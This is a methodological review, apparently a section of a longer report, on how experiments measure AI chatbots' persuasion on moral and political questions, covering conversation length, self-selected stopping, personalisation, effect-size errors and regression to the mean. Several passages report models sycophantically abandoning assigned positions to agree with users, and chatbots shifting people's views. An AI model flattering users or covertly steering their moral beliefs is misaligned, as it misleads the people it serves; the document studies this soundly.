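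Havin and Kleinman conclude that the format makes no meaningful difference, but their study was too small to show this. If conversation were 41% more effective, as in the GPT-4o comparison, the bot would have changed about 26% of answers instead of 19.2%. Even if each person's five answers were independent, which is a generous assumption, the margin of error for the difference between the formats would be about 7 percentage points either way, just wide enough to allow for an advantage of that size. They also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They label these BF10, which normally measures support for a difference, but interpret them as support for no difference, so the label is probably a mistake.

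The chats may not have given people much more to read, either. One chat covered all five questions, and a second model shortened each of the bot's messages before participants saw it. The bot's opinions were also random, so sometimes it agreed with the participant from the start and there was nothing to argue about.

Jiang and colleagues came closer to matching the time people spent. Their comparison group read a statement against their own view, could search the web, and had to reflect for at least ten minutes, the same minimum as for the chats. On a five-point scale, opinions moved by an average of 0.75 steps in the comparison group and 0.87 steps after a chat with the standard chatbot. The margin of error for the difference runs from about 0.2 steps in favour of the statement to nearly 0.5 in favour of the chat. A 41% advantage would be 0.3 steps, which is within that range, so this result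 does not contradict the larger study. The researchers compressed participants' answers from a nine-point scale to five points before the analysis, which may have erased some small changes.

Hölbling and colleagues recorded whether each experiment in their meta-analysis was interactive, but their effect sizes compare models with human persuaders. If conversation made both more persuasive by the same amount, the effect sizes would not change. The best available evidence therefore comes from the 2025 political experiments, which found a moderate advantage for conversation but did not establish its cause.

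### Limiting the model to human speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans* provides more direct evidence on length, because the researchers shortened the model's messages in one condition. Its first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. A website paired each participant with either an AI model or a human persuader, without revealing which. The two sides alternated for up to ten turns, and the participant could leave after the second. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they composed every message on the spot. The AI models used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

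Hackenburg and colleagues sought people who could compete with the AI. They ran a four-round online tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

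| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, the second experiment included a constrained AI that had to write about as much as a debater and take about as long. Software delayed each reply by a random time averaging 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because some models kept writing more than the prompt asked for and others wrote less. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

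next target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words after 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. This method matches the average length across the whole experiment, but individual conversations can still be longer or shorter than the debaters'.

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
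|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Delay before each message | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Effect compared with unconstrained AI | – | −4.2 pp | −4.1 pp |

The limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The number of turns hardly changed, so the two AI conditions would have looked equally long in a study that recorded only turns. Minutes would also have been misleading, because participants spent about ten minutes of each constrained conversation just waiting for replies.

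The constrained AI wrote about 350 words per conversation instead of 1,900, a cut of more than 80%, but still moved opinion by nearly 10 pp, or about 70% of the full effect. Similarly, the 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The models and issues differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but both results suggest that the first few hundred words produce most of the effect.

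Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of information. Participants rated the constrained AI's arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points. These ratings are weak evidence about the cause, because someone who is less convinced for any reason may rate the arguments as weaker.

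The experiment changed message length and delay together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Shorter messages contain fewer claims. Slower replies give people time to think of objections, and may also bore them. Testing long messages with a delay and short messages without one would separate the effects, but the researchers did neither. Telling a model to keep its replies short so that a chat about euthanasia feels natural may lower the measured effect, but nobody can yet estimate by how much if the replies still arrive instantly.

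Claim density is a plausible explanation, since the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effects across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Claims were also more closely linked to persuasion than words were. However, the gain per claim is not fixed. At the 0.30 pp per claim estimated in the 2025 experiments, losing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 pp, but it fell by 4.2 pp.

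The coached debaters are also hard to fit into this account. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all conditions, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The debaters may have chosen better claims or made good arguments that a fact-checker would not count as claims.

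### When participants decide when to stop

In most of these experiments, participants largely decide for themselves how long to talk. In both sets of policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they could leave after two turns. Whatever makes someone stay may also make them easier or harder to persuade, so finding that people who talked for longer changed their opinions more would not by itself show that length caused the difference.

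Suppose that a study of euthanasia has 100 participants who are curious and 100 who are set in their views. The curious participants talk for eight turns and shift their views by 12 points. The others stop after two turns and shift by 2 points. Suppose also that all of the shift in both groups happens in the first two turns, so the curious participants' last six turns have no effect.

| How participants get their number of turns | Average movement after 2 turns | Average movement after 8 turns |
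|---|---|---|
| They choose | 2 points | 12 points |
| Researchers assign it at random | 7 points | 7 points |

When people choose how long to talk, six extra turns appear to add 10 points. When length is randomly assigned, both groups contain equal numbers of curious and stubborn people, and the apparent benefit disappears. Letting people choose can also make long conversations look less persuasive than short ones, because someone who is convinced after two turns may stop, while someone who disagrees strongly may argue for all ten. Adjusting for people's first ratings would not remove the bias, because two people who both start at 40 can differ in how willing they are to reconsider.

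A fixed minimum, such as the five messages that Jiang and colleagues required, prevents very short conversations but still lets participants decide how much longer to talk. To remove that choice, researchers have to assign the length themselves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows that this is practical. It randomly assigned 1,170 Americans to chat with an AI companion for either five or 15 minutes and told them which only after they had enrolled. It measured their curiosity and enjoyment, not their opinions, when the chatbot responded to their goodbye, but the same procedure would work for a moral question.

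No study of an ethical question appears to have randomised the number of turns, so it is risky to attribute a difference in results between two such studies to longer conversations in one of them. The results of Teng and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues could depend heavily on length or hardly at all.

Researchers who randomise length should ask people who quit early for a final rating and analyse them in their assigned group. Otherwise, the long-conversation group will again consist mainly of patient or curious participants.

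### Whether the gains level off

Studies can also track when people's opinions move during a conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants to rate a statement on a 0–100 scale after every message from GPT-5. They analysed the paths of 84 people who had discussed "Social media are making people stupid" for four turns. A clustering program sorted the paths into two groups. The 44 people in the first group ended up about 4 points closer to the model's side. The 40 people in the second moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

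The average across all 84 people was about 23 points, but if the two groups are real, hardly anyone was near that average. However, the researchers had told the program to find two groups, so it would have found two even if people varied smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mainly reflects how far people moved in total. The drift back could also be partly regression to the mean, since anyone who by chance marked an unusually high number after an early message would tend to land in the group with large shifts.

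In Sasaki and Inaba (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, 480 people in Japan had a five-turn conversation in which GPT-4.1 encouraged healthier eating. Afterwards, they reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each point. Among the 120 who talked with the persuader alone, acceptance rose early but did not change significantly from the third turn to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth. The gains may have levelled off, or they may have continued in steps too small to detect one at a time.

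Other participants in the same experiment shared the chat with a second AI agent, which was sceptical at first. In two of the conditions, this agent accepted the advice in the third turn, and participants' acceptance jumped then too. When the agent stayed unconvinced, there was no significant jump. How acceptance changes during a conversation therefore depends on what happens in each turn as well as on the number of turns. In a conversation about euthanasia, a person's view could likewise stay the same for five turns and then shift when the model presents an argument the person has never considered.

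Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge from the transcripts whether each human turn showed a change of position in either direction, so participants did not have to rate anything during the conversation. The share of turns with a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each turn and was close to zero after the 20th. But participants could stop after ten minutes and five messages, so only the most talkative reached a 20th turn, and they may have been unusually fond of arguing or unusually sure of their views.

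Gains from longer conversations could level off because the persuader runs out of things to say. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models tried to influence simulated clients for six turns, and another model scored the conversation after each turn. The stronger persuaders kept improving after the weaker ones had levelled off. Smaller models were also more likely to repeat themselves. No people took part, so this is only weak evidence about human persuasion, but it suggests that a plateau found with an older model may not hold for a newer one.

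### Effects of asking repeatedly

Rating the same statement after every message may change people's answers. In the study by Moore and colleagues, each person gave six ratings, including those before and after the conversation. Someone who has just marked 60 may mark 60 again to seem consistent, which would make the curve flatten too early. The repeated question could also make people change their ratings more, by reminding them that the researchers are looking for a change. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can affect behaviour and may encourage people to settle on an answer.

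The nine people in the comparison group kept rating a disputed statement while they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Their ratings moved much less than those of the persuaded participants, so repeated rating alone probably does not produce large shifts. But the extra ratings may still have altered the effect of persuasion. The study could not test this because it had no group that discussed the statement and rated it only at the start and the end.

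Some researchers worry that even a single rating before the conversation could make participants attached to their first answer. In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants therefore answered only one question about feminism beforehand, mixed with questions on social media and climate change. Sasaki and Inaba asked afterwards, which leaves the conversation undisturbed, but participants must then remember what they thought several messages earlier, and they already know how the conversation ended. They may describe a smooth change towards their final view because that makes a sensible story.

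Researchers could avoid both self-selection and repeated rating by randomly assigning people to discuss euthanasia for one, two, four or eight turns and asking them to rate the statement a second time only when the conversation ends. The four group averages would show how the effect varies with conversation length. An extra eight-turn group that rates the statement after every message would show whether repeated rating changes the result.

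## How the user's own stance is asked for and used

The researchers need Ruth's first rating of 40 to see whether her view changes. They may also put it in the model's instructions, use it to decide which side the model argues, or show it to her again at the end. Each of these choices could raise or lower the measured effect.

| Choice | How it could shrink the effect | How it could enlarge the effect |
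|---|---|---|
| Ruth rates euthanasia before the chat | She sticks to her number to seem consistent | She realises that the researchers are looking for a change |
| She explains her rating | She rehearses the case for her own view | She notices that her reasons are weak |
| The model receives her view | It agrees with her too readily | It answers the objections she actually has |
| The model argues against her | It gives way when she pushes back | She has more of the scale left to move along |
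| She sees her old rating when she rates again | She leaves it where it is | She takes it as a request to change something |

### Stating and explaining a view

Asking for a first rating can bias a study's results even when people are randomly assigned to groups. If rating a statement twice raises everyone's ratings, the increase cancels out when the groups are compared. But if committing to a number makes people harder to persuade, this affects only the persuasion group, because no one tries to persuade the comparison group. The study would then underestimate the effect on people who had never rated the statement. Researchers could check for this by asking only a random half of each group for a first rating.

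Asking participants to explain their rating could change the result more than asking for the rating alone, because people may become surer of a view as they argue for it. Confidence seems to make people harder to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered factual questions and then heard from an assistant that disagreed with them. Each extra 10 points of initial confidence was associated with about a quarter lower odds of being persuaded. However, the study did not randomise confidence, and confident people may also have known more.

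In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, every participant explained their first rating in writing, so the results can't show what effect writing the explanation had. A simple test would be to have half of the participants write their reasons after the conversation instead of before it.

### Telling the model what the user thinks

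Personalisation means giving the model information about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three forms of it in 2025. In the simplest, they added the participant's first rating and written reasons to the prompt. In the other two, they trained either the persuading model or the reward model that chose its replies on conversations that included this information and details such as age, education and party. Averaged over all three, personalisation raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 pp (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than a twentieth of the 9.4 pp average effect in those experiments. No single method added more than 1 pp.

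Because everyone wrote down their reasons, this comparison isolates the effect of giving those reasons to the model. But participants whose reasons were not shared with the model could still state them in the first message. The estimate therefore measures the benefit of knowing someone's view in advance, which may be much smaller than the benefit of knowing it at all. It could also combine a gain from better-targeted arguments with a loss from sycophancy.

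Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, measured how strongly a stated view influences a model on moral questions. They gave eight models 78 dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded each model's answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented the dilemma again with a different answer, which they said had been given earlier by the model itself, the user or another AI. For five of the models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model came to favour the planted answer over its original one.

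| Model | Attributed to the model itself | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |

GPT-4o adopted a view far more often when it was attributed to the user than to another AI. This could mean that the model gives extra weight to users' views or that it discounts those of other AIs. In a smaller test on 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 29% of answers attributed to the user, 13% of those attributed to another AI and 11% of those attributed to nobody in particular, which favours the first explanation.

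The differences were much smaller in the newer models. Many experiments on ethical persuasion, including those by Lyu and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, used GPT-4o. Repeating them with a newer model might produce a firmer opponent, even with the same prompt and the same line about what the participant believes. But Wang and Koch presented each view only once, so their finding may not hold in a persuasion study, where a participant can keep pressing for ten minutes.

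People also reveal their side by telling a story from their own point of view. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took posts from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. They gave models each conflict both in the poster's own words and in a neutral third-person version. They scored each pair 1 if the model blamed the poster less in the first-person version, 0 if more, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means the point of view made no overall difference.

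GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were no more lenient when the story was told in the first person. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the cases where it was more lenient towards the narrator outnumbered those where it was harsher by 12 percentage points.

A change of tone was enough to undo this independence. When Isley and colleagues told the models to acknowledge the other person's perspective and soften their disagreement, Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Persuasion researchers often want a chatbot to be warm and attentive, and deep canvassing requires it, so their prompts may weaken the opposition they meant to create. When the models wrote their judgments first and then revised only the tone, they became much more receptive but their scores barely rose, to 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini.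 A persuasive chatbot could likewise draft its argument against Ruth before making it friendlier.

*What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared first-person and third-person accounts of ambiguous social situations, such as a puzzling message from a teacher. The model's answers favored the narrator's reading in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. The difference is 17 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 20 points.

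Other evidence comes from factual questions. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models and found that an incorrect opinion harmed the models' answers most when the user presented it as shared ("we think") and least when the user sounded unsure. They also report an earlier finding that models defer more to first-person opinions than to third-person ones. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), Shaikh and colleagues found substantially more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions. If these patterns hold for moral questions, Ruth will face a more compliant model in a study that makes her open the chat by declaring her position than in one that lets her open with a question.

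### When the model gives way

Jiang and colleagues tracked the model's position as well as the participant's. They assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children or whether high schools should require community service. One group read an opposing statement, another argued with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4o, and a third argued with a personalised version that had the participant's rating, confidence, written reasons, demographic details and answers to several other questions. After each chat, the researchers asked the model to rate its own agreement with the topic, based on the whole conversation.

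| Group | Average change in people's ratings | Average change in the model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are in steps on a five-point scale. The zero in the first row is by design, since a statement cannot respond to anyone. In the chats, the model typically began at the end of the scale farthest from the participant's position and finished closer to neutral.

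This weakens the treatment. The researchers meant to test what happens when a chatbot argues against people, but many participants got one that disagreed at first and then increasingly agreed. If Ruth describes how an aunt felt pressed to stop being a burden, and the model replies that her worry is justified and that the law should perhaps stay as it is, she has less reason to change her rating. She may even become more certain, because she seems to have won the argument. The measured effect is still correct for this chatbot, but it underestimates the effect of sustained disagreement.

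The weakening probably also varies between participants, because those who argued back gave the model the most to agree with. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, about 40% of the messages containing a logical argument, an emotional appeal or a personal story preceded a shift in the model's position. People with firm views would therefore tend to receive the weakest opposition, and they would look more stubborn in the results than they are.

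However, a concession can help a persuader, because someone who hears that their worry is reasonable may listen more willingly to the next point. In a preregistered experiment with 200 people, Isley and colleagues found that participants expected a person in the wrong to be more likely to listen to a receptive reply than to a blunt one with the same verdict. These were predictions about how someone else would react, so they don't show that receptive replies change minds. They do suggest that researchers should stop the model from abandoning its conclusion but let it admit that the other side has a point.

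### How far people moved towards the chatbot

The conclusion that human opinions "barely shifted" is based on the difference between 0.75 and 0.87. In these averages, every change counts as positive, whether the person moved towards the opposing argument or away from it. Two groups can therefore have similar averages even if one moved mostly in one direction and the other moved both ways.

The other published figures suggest that this happened. In the standard group, the average distance between the participant's rating and the model's shrank from 3.46 steps to 1.71, a reduction of 1.75. The model's own rating changed by 1.19 steps on average. Even if all of the model's changes were towards the participant, the participants must have covered the rest:

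movement by participants towards the model ≥ 1.75 − 1.19 = 0.56 steps

Jiang and colleagues also estimate that the distance shrank by 1.77 steps more in the standard group than in the group that read a statement. The distance in the standard group shrank by 1.75 steps in total, so the distance in the statement group can hardly have changed. Since the statement stayed the same, its readers must have moved away from it about as much as towards it.

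By this estimate, the chatbot moved people towards its side by at least half a step more than the statement did. The margin of error is roughly 0.4 steps either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A shift of 0.56 steps is 14% of the scale's length, close to the 15.2 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed with the model. The reconstruction relies on rounded averages, and someone with the original data should check it by scoring each change as towards or away from the model. Still, the way Jiang and colleagues summarised change probably explains part of the apparent contrast between this experiment and the large shifts that Teng and colleagues reported.

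Most of the narrowing still came from the model. Among the 84 people in the standard group, the two sides moved closer without swapping positions in 69 chats. The model moved further in 44 of these, the participant moved further in 22, and they moved equally in three.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people's ratings and the model's, but their figures are too uncertain to support this. The personalised chatbot changed people's ratings by 0.06 steps more than the standard one, with a margin of error of almost 0.4. The model's own rating changed by 0.29 steps more, with a margin of error of about 0.34. The much larger political experiments found that personalisation made the model slightly more persuasive. That estimate is more reliable, though it concerns other topics and does not include changes in the model's own position.

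Participants reported that the chatbot had moved closer to their view, but by much less than the ratings showed. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the sycophancy of the standard version at 4.6 on average and that of the personalised version at 4.4. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants to report that a chatbot has stopped carrying out its assigned task. They need to read or score the transcripts, ideally turn by turn.

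How quickly a model gives way also depends on the model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 had switched its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Human participants may argue less persistently than models do. But with a difference this large, two teams could give different models the same instruction to oppose the user and test quite different amounts of opposition.

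### Showing people their earlier answers

Participants in an online study of moral concern for digital minds were asked to revise their earlier answers instead of answering the questions again from scratch. The study described chimpanzees and future "digital humans", which are complete computer simulations of people's brains and bodies, to 400 Americans. Participants rated how bad it would be to harm each being compared with harming a typical human, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated each being's intelligence and capacity to suffer.

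The researchers then randomly assigned each person to discuss one of the two beings. Participants first wrote down their reasons for their harm rating. GPT-4o then tried, over four rounds of conversation, to convince them that harming that being is as wrong as harming a human. The model had the same goal for everyone, so it did not argue against participants who already agreed. At the end, the researchers showed participants their original ratings and told them to change them only if their views had changed.

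| Being discussed | Harm rating before | Harm rating after | Rise | Reported Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans | 44.4 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 0.59 |
| Chimpanzees | 83.9 | 87.6 | 3.7 | 0.36 |

Showing participants their earlier answer reduces accidental changes, because someone whose view hasn't changed doesn't have to remember whether she marked 40 or 45. But it can also discourage people from reporting real changes, because leaving a slider alone takes no effort and moving it means admitting a change of mind.

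The instruction may have had the opposite effect. It told participants that the researchers were interested in change, just after a chatbot had spent four rounds asking them to change. Someone who had enjoyed the conversation could easily add a few points to acknowledge it. Participants rated the model's respectfulness at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and those who found it more respectful changed their harm ratings more. This could be because people rewarded a polite chatbot, or because people who had been convinced then judged it more kindly.

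The researchers warn that demand effects probably explain some or much of the change. They tried to reduce the problem by using each group as a comparison for the other. For example, they compared the change in ratings of digital humans among people who had discussed digital humans with the change among people who had discussed chimpanzees. This removes any general tendency to raise all the ratings, but not a demand effect that leads participants to raise only the rating of the being they had discussed.

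The comparison could also hide part of a real effect. An argument that suffering matters whoever experiences it applies to both chimpanzees and digital humans. If talking about chimpanzees also made people more concerned about digital humans, subtracting that rise would make the conversations about digital humans look less effective than they were.

The values of d also need care because they depend on which standard deviation is used. Harm ratings of digital humans had a standard deviation of 36.1 before the chat, so a rise of 12.5 points is 0.35 of a baseline SD. The reported 0.59 appears to use the standard deviation of the changes instead. For chimpanzees, using the baseline SD gives about 0.17, half the reported figure. If the other group's ratings hardly moved, the published numbers imply a correlation of about 0.85 between the first and second ratings of digital humans. Showing people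 their old answers probably raised this correlation, which would increase d without increasing the average change.

Researchers could test the effect of displaying the old ratings by showing them to a random half of the participants. They could also separate the display from the instruction, for instance by showing the old rating without mentioning change.

### What beliefs about sentience add

Concern for digital humans may have risen partly because a non-moral belief changed. The description said that these beings would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as ordinary people, but participants rated their capacity to suffer at only 53.7 on average, so many evidently did not accept the premise. After participants discussed digital humans, the average rating rose to 63.7.

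In the researchers' analysis, each extra point on capacity to suffer was associated with 0.65 more points on the harm scale. At that rate, a 10-point rise in capacity to suffer would account for about 6.5 of the 12.5 points. Most of the participants' messages were also about whether the being could suffer. GPT-4o may therefore have changed people's views on whether a simulation can suffer more than their views on how to treat beings that can.

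This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the model argued about sentience and morality together, so the experiment did not vary belief in sentience on its own. A participant who raised the harm rating to please the researchers might also have raised the suffering rating to match. The study's mediation analysis attributes 5.92 points of the change to sentience for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. These two figures are probably swapped, since harm ratings for chimpanzees rose by only 3.7 points in total.

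A cleaner test would have one model argue only that digital humans can suffer, and another argue only that suffering matters equally in any being. A study of euthanasia could make a similar distinction by asking about factual beliefs, such as how often patients request it under pressure, alongside the moral rating. Researchers could then see whether a conversation changed Ruth's view of what is right or of what happens in hospitals.

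### Room to move

Harm ratings rose by more than three times as many points for digital humans as for chimpanzees, but this does not show that people are more open to persuasion about digital humans. Ratings for chimpanzees started at an average of 83.9, which is 16.1 points below the top of the scale, while ratings for digital humans started an average of 55.6 points below it.

| Being discussed | Room left on the scale | Rise | Share of the room covered |
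|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans | 55.6 | 12.5 | 22% |
| Chimpanzees | 16.1 | 3.7 | 23% |

When the change is divided by the room left on the scale, the two conversations did equally well. A ceiling effect would produce this result, because people who start near the top of a scale cannot move much, however convincing they find the argument. The researchers list this as one possible explanation for the difference in raw points. They also suggest that people have thought less about digital humans, or that a bias against digital beings is easier to shift than a bias against other species. Dividing by the room left does not settle the matter, because a good argument need not move people a fixed share of the remaining distance. But a ceiling effect would be enough to explain the difference in raw points.

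The same problem arises when researchers ask whom AI persuades best. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders on political issues was 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, who were relatively opposed to the stance, and 3.7 pp among people at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the smaller lead may partly reflect less room for change.

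Suppose that, on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, an AI always moves people 30% of the way from their starting point to 100, and a human persuader always moves them 20%. Someone who starts at 20 gains 24 points from the AI and 16 from the human, a lead of 8 points for the AI. Someone who starts at 70 gains 9 and 6, a lead of 3. The AI is one and a half times as persuasive in both cases, but its lead in points is smaller for the person who already agreed more.

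The AI may also have a special advantage with opponents. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% ended up supporting it with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% with the groups of human persuaders. This shows that the AI does better among opponents, but not that its advantage there is larger than their extra room to move would allow. A study could test this by having both the AI and humans argue *against* the stance with initial supporters, who would then have plenty of room to move. If the AI's lead grew to match its lead among opponents, the ceiling would be the better explanation.

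How much people already knew about the issue made a smaller difference. The AI's lead was 7.0 percentage points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This fits the idea that the AI persuades by supplying information, since informed people have less to learn.

Researchers can reduce ceiling effects by choosing issues with moderate public support, so that opinions can move either way. Hackenburg and colleagues chose ten such issues for the first part of their 2025 political experiments, and a study of ethical questions could do the same by first testing its statements on a separate sample. Researchers can also have the model argue against each participant's first rating, as Jiang and colleagues did. This gives everyone room to move, but regression to the mean will look like persuasion unless researchers measure it in a comparison group and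 subtract it.

Whether the chatbot argues for a fixed position or against each participant's own view can change the measured effect considerably. The most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 political experiments moved opinion by 15.9 percentage points among all participants and 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. If a euthanasia study has its chatbot always argue against the participant, its result will resemble the second figure more than the first, even if the chatbot is no more persuasive.

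## What small samples can and cannot show

When a chatbot always argues against a participant's first rating, chance changes in the ratings can look like persuasion, and a small sample makes the two harder to tell apart. Teng and colleagues used this design with 53 people and reported some of the largest effects in the field.

The participants were young adults, averaging 23 years old, recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each read eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler or a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him. They had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each event was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). After each rating, they spoke aloud for five minutes to a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model, which replied in text, and then rated the event again. The chatbot discussed the event in four rounds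 and something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

In the four persuasive rounds, the model had instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. If the rating was 5, the model picked a direction at random. It had to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach", work mainly through questions and never reveal which way it was pushing.

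### The results on a common scale

A scale from 1 to 9 has eight steps, so each step equals 12.5 pp on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rounds | People | Before | After | Two weeks later | Immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings pushed up | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | +16 pp |
| Ratings pushed down | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | −6 pp |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | 0 pp |

The table covers the 47 people who returned for the follow-up. The first row includes only 26 of them because the other 21 never rated a persuasion event below 5.

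In the large political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, average effects mostly fall between 8 and 13 pp. Those averages include people who already agreed with the model, whereas the Hong Kong chatbot argued against nearly everyone, so its results are better compared with the 15.2 pp shift among people who initially disagreed. The Hong Kong study's upward shift of 16 pp is almost the same, and its downward shift is less than half as large. The 0.56 steps reconstructed earlier from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues come to 14% of their scale. Measured in points, the study with the huge effect and the study in which opinions "barely shifted" may have found shifts of similar size.

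The Hong Kong figures are also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 24 percentage points for the upward shift and 3 to 9 percentage points for the downward one.

### What the printed effect sizes seem to be

Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.576 for the immediate upward shift. Dividing the shift of 1.25 points by the standard deviation of the first ratings, 0.895, gives 1.40. That value is high mainly because the group includes only ratings below 5, which limits their standard deviation. In a pilot study, 42 other people rated the same eight events, and the standard deviation for a single event averaged about 2.4 points. Dividing by that average instead gives 0.51 SD for the upward shift and 0.21 SD for the downward shift.

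The third option is to divide by the standard deviation of the changes. The article doesn't label any number as such, but its p values make it possible to work out. If 1.576 were the average change divided by the SD of the changes, the test statistic would be t = 1.576 × √26 ≈ 8.0, and p would be far below 0.001. The article gives p = 0.001. If 1.576 is itself the SD of the changes, then

t = 1.25 ÷ (1.576 ÷ √26) ≈ 4.04

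which gives p = 0.001 after the correction for three comparisons that the researchers applied. The number printed as d therefore appears to be the number they should have divided by. The correct value would be 1.25 ÷ 1.576, or about 0.79.

For the follow-up result, d is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. If d is again read as a standard deviation, 2.269 reproduces the printed p value of 0.008, while 2.069 would give about 0.004, so the abstract probably contains a typing error. The next table applies all three calculations to the four main results.

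| Shift | Printed d | Using SD of first ratings | Using SD of pilot ratings | Using SD of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, immediately | 1.576 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Up, two weeks later | 2.269 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Down, immediately | 0.826 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Down, two weeks later | 1.052 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The last column assumes that every printed d is really an SD of changes. The 1.6 SD figure is not safe to quote until someone with the original data confirms this, which would take a few minutes.

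### Regression to the mean

Students who do extremely well on a midterm tend to do slightly worse on the final, even though they have learned no less. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) use this example in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* to explain regression to the mean. An extreme score usually reflects some temporary influence, such as luck, that is unlikely to recur. Similarly, a participant with 13 seconds to judge a father's career plans for his son may mark 3 partly out of haste, then mark 4 the next time for no particular reason.

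The size of this drift depends on the correlation r between the two ratings. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, work through an example about height. Parents and children both average 68.2 inches, and the correlation between their heights is 0.5. Parents who are 70.2 inches tall are one standard deviation above average, and their children will on average be only half a standard deviation above it, at 69.6 inches. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, the general rule is

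expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Subtracting the first rating from both sides gives the drift:

expected drift = (1 − r) × (average − first rating)

The drift is zero if r is 1, and it grows with the distance between the first rating and the average.

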